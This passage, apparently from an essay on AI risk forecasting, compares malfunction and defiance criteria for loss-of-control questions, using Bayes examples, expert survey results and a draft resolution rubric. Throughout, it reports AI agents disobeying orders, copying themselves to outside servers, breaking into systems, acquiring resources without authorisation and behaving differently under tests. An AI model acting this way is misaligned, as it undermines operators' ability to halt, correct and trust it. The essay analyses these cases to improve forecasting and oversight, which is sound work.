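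These numbers are far below the 80% that Metaculus showed for an AI malfunction causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage by the end of 2031. The financial threshold probably explains much of the difference. The CrowdStrike outage caused about $5 billion in damage, which is above Metaculus's threshold but far below the panel's $100 billion. Either of the 737 MAX crashes would easily have met the panel's threshold of 50 deaths if the planes' software had counted as AI. An event that meets the panel's definition will probably do so through deaths.

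The forecasters didn't have to choose between malfunction and defiance, but the causes they expected give some idea of which events the 62% covers. They most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

Infrastructure errors and transport accidents mostly belong under the malfunction criterion, while deliberate use of AI as a weapon belongs under neither. Cyberattacks could fall under either criterion or neither, because the attacker could be a criminal with an obedient agent or, as at Hugging Face, the agents themselves. The institute's summary doesn't list an AI turning against its operators as a separate cause. The 62% is therefore best treated as an upper limit for both criteria at that threshold. The probability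 under the defiance criterion should be well below 62%, but the survey doesn't show how far below.

In the same survey, experts gave a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and a 5% chance if it is rapid. Someone who extends the accident rate of 2010–2026 into the 2030s implicitly assumes that the speed of AI progress won't affect that rate.

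### The date of the event and the date of the ruling

A forecast date usually refers to when an event happens, but a question resolves only when somebody can establish that the event met the rules. Under the malfunction criterion, this can happen quickly. Knight, for example, announced its loss the next day.

A ruling on the cause takes longer. The SEC published its findings on Knight more than 14 months after the loss, and Indonesian investigators took about a year to publish their final report on the Lion Air crash. Reports on the Hugging Face attack came out a little over six weeks after the break-in ended, but those investigators could read the agents' reasoning. An investigation without that access could take as long as Knight's or never reach a conclusion.

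Incidents can be judged sooner if the judgement doesn't depend on what the system had been told. In early August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* assessed the summer's incidents against the institute's own list of warning signs. It called Claude's conduct in Anthropic's tests "a clear case of unauthorized resource acquisition". That label may be fair, but the same conduct resolves NO under a rule that requires disobedience.

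The delay lowers the probability if the rules require proof by the closing date. Suppose defiance events occur at the illustrative rate of 0.05 a year and each investigation takes a year. An event in the fifth year of a five-year question then comes too late to count, so the probability falls from 22% to 18%. If a ruling that doesn't depend on motive takes a month, the probability for either kind of event falls only from 78% to 77%.

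The delay lowers the probability much more when the rate is rising, because more of the expected events fall in the final year. In the example where defiance doubles annually, losing the fifth year cuts the probability from 79% to 53%. This 26-point drop has nothing to do with how AI systems behave, and a question writer can avoid it by setting one deadline for the event and a later one for the ruling.

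Pending investigations also distort the record that forecasters use to estimate rates. At the end of July 2026, for example, a count of proven acts of defiance would not yet have included the attack on Hugging Face. Counts of defiance for the most recent months will therefore usually be too low, while counts of runaway automation will be closer to complete.

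## What does a YES tell under each criterion, and can a wording keep them apart?

Forecasting questions are also useful to people who don't make forecasts. An insurer may want to know how much damage to prepare for, a regulator may want to know which rules to write, and a researcher may want to know whether AI systems are developing dangerous aims. One of them may learn almost nothing from a YES that helps another.

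### The case for counting malfunctions

If a dosing program poisons a town's water, the casualties are the same whether or not the program had a goal, so hospitals and insurers have good reason to prefer the malfunction criterion. But the cause affects what happens next. The dosing program will make the same mistake whenever its sensor breaks, and an engineer can replace the sensor. A defiant agent may work around whatever the engineers try, so the same initial damage could lead to a much larger loss. An insurer who cares only about the total could ask how much damage AI systems will do, without using the phrase "loss of control".

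Motives are also hard to verify. A resolver can often establish the damage and its timing from public records, but evidence about motive is usually in logs that the developer controls. Motive could be proved in the Hugging Face attack, but only because OpenAI let outsiders read the transcripts. This difficulty is a reason to write the rule carefully, but a poor reason to count something else. Counting all deaths wouldn't tell police the murder rate, even if murders were hard to prove. A question can avoid much of the difficulty by asking whether the system broke an explicit instruction, which is far easier to check than why it did so.

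The best argument for counting malfunctions is that an AI can cause a catastrophe without pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose a model that balances a continent's electricity supply misreads a fault and shuts down power stations for three weeks in January. Thousands of people could die, but a question that uses the defiance criterion would resolve NO.

Even people who worry mainly about AI systems with bad goals take accidents seriously. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked forecasters for separate probabilities that AI would cause human extinction intentionally and unintentionally by 2100. The median answers were 12% and 3% in a group concerned about AI, and 0.02% and 0.01% in a sceptical group. "Unintentionally" may include an AI that kills people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, so the 3% isn't an estimate for pure malfunctions. But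 it is large enough that a NO under the defiance criterion wouldn't show that AI is safe.

### The case for counting only defiance

Ordinary software already gets out of control, as the CrowdStrike update did. If a question covers any automated system, a YES in 2031 might mean only that companies still install faulty updates.

This objection is much weaker against a malfunction question limited to AI systems. A YES would then show that somebody had given an unreliable model enough access to do great damage. We would learn something about AI from that, but not much about what AI systems are trying to do.

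The two kinds of event also call for different remedies. Runaway automation calls for testing before installation, limits on how much a program can do per minute, and a stop switch that staff know when to use. Defiance calls for changes to what a model pursues, such as no longer rewarding the kind of shortcuts that OpenAI found it had rewarded in training. Somebody who sees only "YES, an AI caused a loss of control" can't tell which remedies to fund and could easily choose the wrong ones. More testing may not reveal a defiant model if it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and retraining a model won't fix a broken sensor.

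The remedies for malfunction and defiance overlap, because a stop switch also works on a defiant agent that hasn't found a way around it, and better monitoring would help with both. The remedies differ enough to justify recording the cause of each event, but not enough to justify ignoring events that had no goal behind them.

### How far a YES should move an estimate

We can use Bayes' rule to test the claim that we learn little from a malfunction. The rule compares how likely an event is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that alignment is hard, meaning developers will struggle to make capable models pursue what people intend. The numbers in this example are invented.

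If there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard, then it is hard in 200 of 1,000 possible futures and easy in the other 800. Suppose a malfunction question resolves YES in 75% of the hard futures and 70% of the easy ones, because broken sensors and careless staff are common in both. That gives 150 hard futures and 560 easy ones with a YES. Alignment is hard in 150 of these 710 futures, or 21%, so a YES barely raises the estimate from 20%.

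Suppose a defiance question resolves YES in 30% of the hard futures and 5% of the easy ones. It then resolves YES in 60 hard futures and 40 easy ones, so a YES raises the probability of a hard future from 20% to 60%. A NO leaves 140 hard futures out of 900, which lowers the probability to about 16%.

The ratio between the two percentages determines how much a YES changes the odds that alignment is hard. Those odds start at 1 to 4. A defiance YES is six times as likely if alignment is hard, so it multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 4. A malfunction YES multiplies them by only 75 ÷ 70, or about 1.07.

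The last two rows of this table show how the results change if the resolver sometimes mistakes a malfunction for defiance or misses half of the real cases.

| Question (invented figures) | Chance of YES if alignment is hard | Chance of YES if it is easy | Estimate after a YES | Estimate after a NO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 75% | 70% | 21% | 17% |
| Defiance | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| Defiance, with a mistaken YES in 10% of futures that have no defiance | 37% | 14.5% | 39% | 16% |
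| Defiance, with half of the real cases missed | 15% | 2.5% | 60% | 18% |

Mistaken YES rulings make a YES much less informative, so that it now raises the estimate to only 39%. Missed cases don't weaken a YES, though they make a NO slightly less informative. Someone who wants to learn about alignment should therefore require good evidence for a YES, even if some real cases fail to meet that standard.

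One reason not to give the 60% too much weight is that the defiance question resolves YES in only 100 of the 1,000 futures. The most likely result is a NO, which moves the estimate by about four points.

The ratio of six to one also depends on how much damage the question requires. AI agents already disobey in small ways, so a defiance question with no damage threshold is almost certain to resolve YES whether alignment is hard or easy, and we would learn nothing from that about which is true. The threshold has to be high enough that defiance on that scale would be surprising if alignment were easy.

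The malfunction question is more informative about other hypotheses. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that companies supervise their AI systems badly. If the question has a 90% chance of resolving YES under bad supervision and a 50% chance under good supervision, a YES raises the regulator's estimate to 64% and a NO lowers it to 17%.

### Which events would move sceptical and concerned forecasters

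Some forecasters have given real estimates of this kind. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. After eight weeks of reading and argument, neither group had moved far towards the other. The median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%.

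Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely an existential catastrophe would be if certain events happened by 2030, and calculated the estimate each answer implied if the event didn't happen. The table gives the median estimate in both cases. Participants spent about an hour on each question marked "one hour" and about ten minutes on each of the others.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: if it happens / if not | Concerned: if it happens / if not |
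|---|---|---|
| An AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 0.25% / 0.10% | 32% / 22% |
| An AI autonomously and intentionally changes or heavily influences an election result | 1.0% / 0.10% | 20% / 21% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 0.20% / 0.12% | 30% / 18% |
| Evaluators find that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown (one hour) | 1.0% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |
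| Two AI disasters, the second much larger than the first (ten minutes) | 0.32% / 0.10% | 37% / 23% |
| The same two disasters (one hour) | 1.3% / 0.10% | 17% / 23% |

The sceptics would respond more to an AI deliberately swinging an election than to a single disaster with 10,000 deaths and no stated cause. We would expect this if they learned more from evidence of an AI's aims than from damage. It is only a hint, because the two events differ in many other ways and each group was tiny.

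A moderator asked one sceptic, given the alias Blake, about a case very close to the defiance criterion. In it, an AI told to do something harmless, such as book a table for dinner, instead tried to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Blake called this "somewhat useful" as a test but wouldn't change his or her forecast much, because Blake already accepted that such behaviour was plausible. Proof that it had caused real physical harm would matter a little more, and harm that continued or grew would matter more still. For a sceptic like Blake, a defiance question needs a damage threshold to be worth asking.

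The concerned group's medians show no such pattern. They hardly change for the election and rise by 12 points for the attempted shutdown. The evaluators' finding would narrow the gap between the two groups more than any other event, but only by about 5% on average. Most of that narrowing would come from a NO, which would reassure the concerned group a little. The question is also about what a model can do, and a model that evades shutdown because a tester told it to isn't defying anyone.

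The two disasters produced the strangest result. The first has to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days, and the second has to kill 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage within three years. Assuming that the disasters happened raised the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe when they spent ten minutes on the question, but lowered it when they spent an hour.

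A warning event can lower the estimate because people react to it. Disasters on that scale might push governments and companies to take precautions before AI could do something worse. Blake made the same point about the dinner booking, writing that "a warning shot of this limited nature could decrease risk". There is some evidence that the concerned group thinks this way too. Six of its members lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited the attention policymakers and the public had started to pay to AI risk.

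The reversal also shows how fragile these numbers are. In the one-hour version, one concerned participant gave a 90% chance of catastrophe if the disasters happened, and another gave 6%. The longer version came with clarifications, which may have changed what people imagined. Under these, a terrorist's use of AI to build a far deadlier bioweapon would count, as would an AI acting autonomously. The question therefore mixed malfunction, defiance and deliberate misuse, so we can't tell from the answers which of them would prompt the most useful reaction.

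This complicates the Bayes example, where the chance that alignment is hard rose to 60% after a defiance YES. A reader could accept that figure and still lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, if they expected the event to frighten developers into solving the problem. A malfunction might have less of this effect, because if investigators traced a disaster to a broken sensor, developers would probably respond by improving the sensors.

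Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that people read what they already expect into a vague question. If a question asks whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster may picture one that holds out against powerful governments, while a sceptic pictures one that meets the question's criteria only on a technicality. They may then appear to disagree about what a YES would mean when they are imagining different events. Better wording can reduce this problem but can't remove it.

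### A draft of two linked questions

The two questions below use the same events, the same threshold and the same resolver.

> **Question 1 (runaway):** Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, will an AI system cause at least ten deaths or $100 million of unintended damage that its operators could not halt in time?
>
> **Question 2 (defiance):** In the same period, will an AI system cause such damage by disobeying an explicit instruction in pursuit of a goal?

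For each event that might count, the resolver answers four questions in order:

1. **Was it an AI system?** The resolver uses the definition in the EU AI Act, including the recital that excludes software following only rules that people wrote. If the answer is no, the event counts for neither question.
2. **Did it act outside its instructions?** A developer or user must have told the system in words to stop, or not to do this kind of thing, and the order must have reached it. Safety training, messages from other agents and general advice to be careful don't count as instructions. If two orders conflict and nobody has ranked them, breaking either one doesn't count.
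3. **Could its operators have halted it before the damage reached the threshold?** The resolver judges them by what they knew at the time, so ignorance counts as inability. If they could have halted it, the event counts for neither question.
4. **Does the evidence show that it was pursuing a goal?** The system must still have had the instruction when it acted, and must have expected that disobeying would help it achieve something. It doesn't matter who set the goal or whether the plan would have worked.

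Question 1 resolves YES if the system was an AI and nobody could have halted it in time, whatever the answers to the second and fourth steps. Question 2 resolves YES only if the system also broke an instruction in pursuit of a goal. A fall in a company's market value doesn't count as damage, and Rosenberg and colleagues also excluded it.

A three-member panel makes the ruling, and on Metaculus it could serve as the Resolution Council. People concerned about AI catastrophe nominate one member, sceptics nominate another, and those two choose an experienced accident investigator as the third. No member may work for the developer or have money at stake in the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues planned a similar balance for a question on AI regulation, where each camp would recommend half the panel.

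The balance matters because forecasters may ignore a ruling from people they don't trust. Another question in the collaboration asked whether a panel chosen by the concerned team would agree that someone had found a theoretical solution to alignment. A YES would have cut the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe to 2%, but wouldn't have changed the sceptics' median. On the question about evaluators, a sceptic with the alias Eve saw "powerful incentives for safety organizations" to find that the dangerous abilities had technically appeared.

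The panel has until the end of 2033 to rule on events that happened by the end of 2031. At each step, every member writes a probability that the answer is yes. A median of at least 80% counts as a yes, a median of 20% or less counts as a no, and anything in between is unclear. If an unclear step could change the ruling on a question, that question resolves Ambiguous, unless another event has already made it a YES.

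Resolving these cases NO would be simpler, but a developer could then get a NO on Question 2 by refusing to release its logs, and readers might take that NO as evidence of safety. An Ambiguous ruling, however, leaves forecasters without a score after a wait of up to seven years.

A question writer who expects no access to logs can drop the fourth step and ask only whether an AI system caused the damage by disobeying an explicit instruction. The panel then needs to know what the system was told and what it did, but not why it did it. This version counts some malfunctions, such as an agent whose software deleted an order from its memory, so a YES should be weaker evidence that alignment is hard than a defiance YES, but stronger than a malfunction YES. To use invented figures again, if the question resolved YES in 40% of futures where alignment is hard and 15% of those where it is easy, a YES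 would raise the estimated probability that alignment is hard from 20% to 40%.

Every event that counts for Question 2 also counts for the middle option, and every one that counts for the middle option also counts for Question 1. The probabilities therefore cannot decrease in that order. If forecasters give 30% to Question 2 and 25% to Question 1, some of them have misread the rules.

Asking both questions also separates two different situations that the malfunction question alone combines. In the invented example, a malfunction YES left the estimate at 21%, which is an average over both situations. If the defiance question also resolves YES, the estimate should rise to 60%. If it resolves NO, 90 hard futures and 520 easy ones remain, and the estimate should fall to 15%. A large accident without defiance is therefore mildly reassuring about alignment, even if it is alarming in other ways.

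### How the draft handles the earlier cases

The table below applies the four steps to cases from earlier sections, assuming enough damage to reach the threshold in every case except the payroll agent's, which involved none. A dash means the resolver doesn't need to answer.

| Case | AI system? | Instruction broken? | Could staff have halted it in time? | Goal shown? | Question 1 | Middle option | Question 2 |
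|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's router, the 737 MAX flight software and the CrowdStrike update | No | – | – | – | NO | NO | NO |
| Chlorine overdose, if an AI system set the dose | Yes | No | No | – | YES | NO | NO |
| Wiener's bottle factory, if an AI system ran it | Yes | No | No | – | YES | NO | NO |
| Payroll agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | NO | NO | NO |
| Agent that copied itself to outside servers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | YES | YES | YES |
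| Knight's imaginary trading model, ignoring an order to stop for a higher score | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | YES | YES | YES |
| Summer Yue's inbox | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | YES | YES | Ambiguous |
| Kiro's outage at AWS | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | YES | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | YES | YES | YES |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Yes | No | No | – | YES | NO | NO |

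None of the real AI incidents in the table is known to have reached the threshold, so neither question would have clearly resolved YES by now if the draft had been open since 2010. That is good for a new question, because a YES would mean a more damaging AI incident than any yet confirmed.

The middle option helps most in cases like Yue's, because her order to wait is on record but the agent's reason for breaking it isn't known. The Kiro outage is harder, because the panel would first have to find out what users had told Kiro.

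Question 2 excludes the Anthropic break-ins only because nobody had explicitly forbidden the attacks, so a developer could make a YES less likely by giving its agents fewer explicit instructions. Replacing "disobeying an explicit instruction" with "doing what it recognised its users would not want" would close that gap for Claude Opus 4.7. But the panel would then have to judge what the model understood as well as why it acted, and would need the developer's logs for both.
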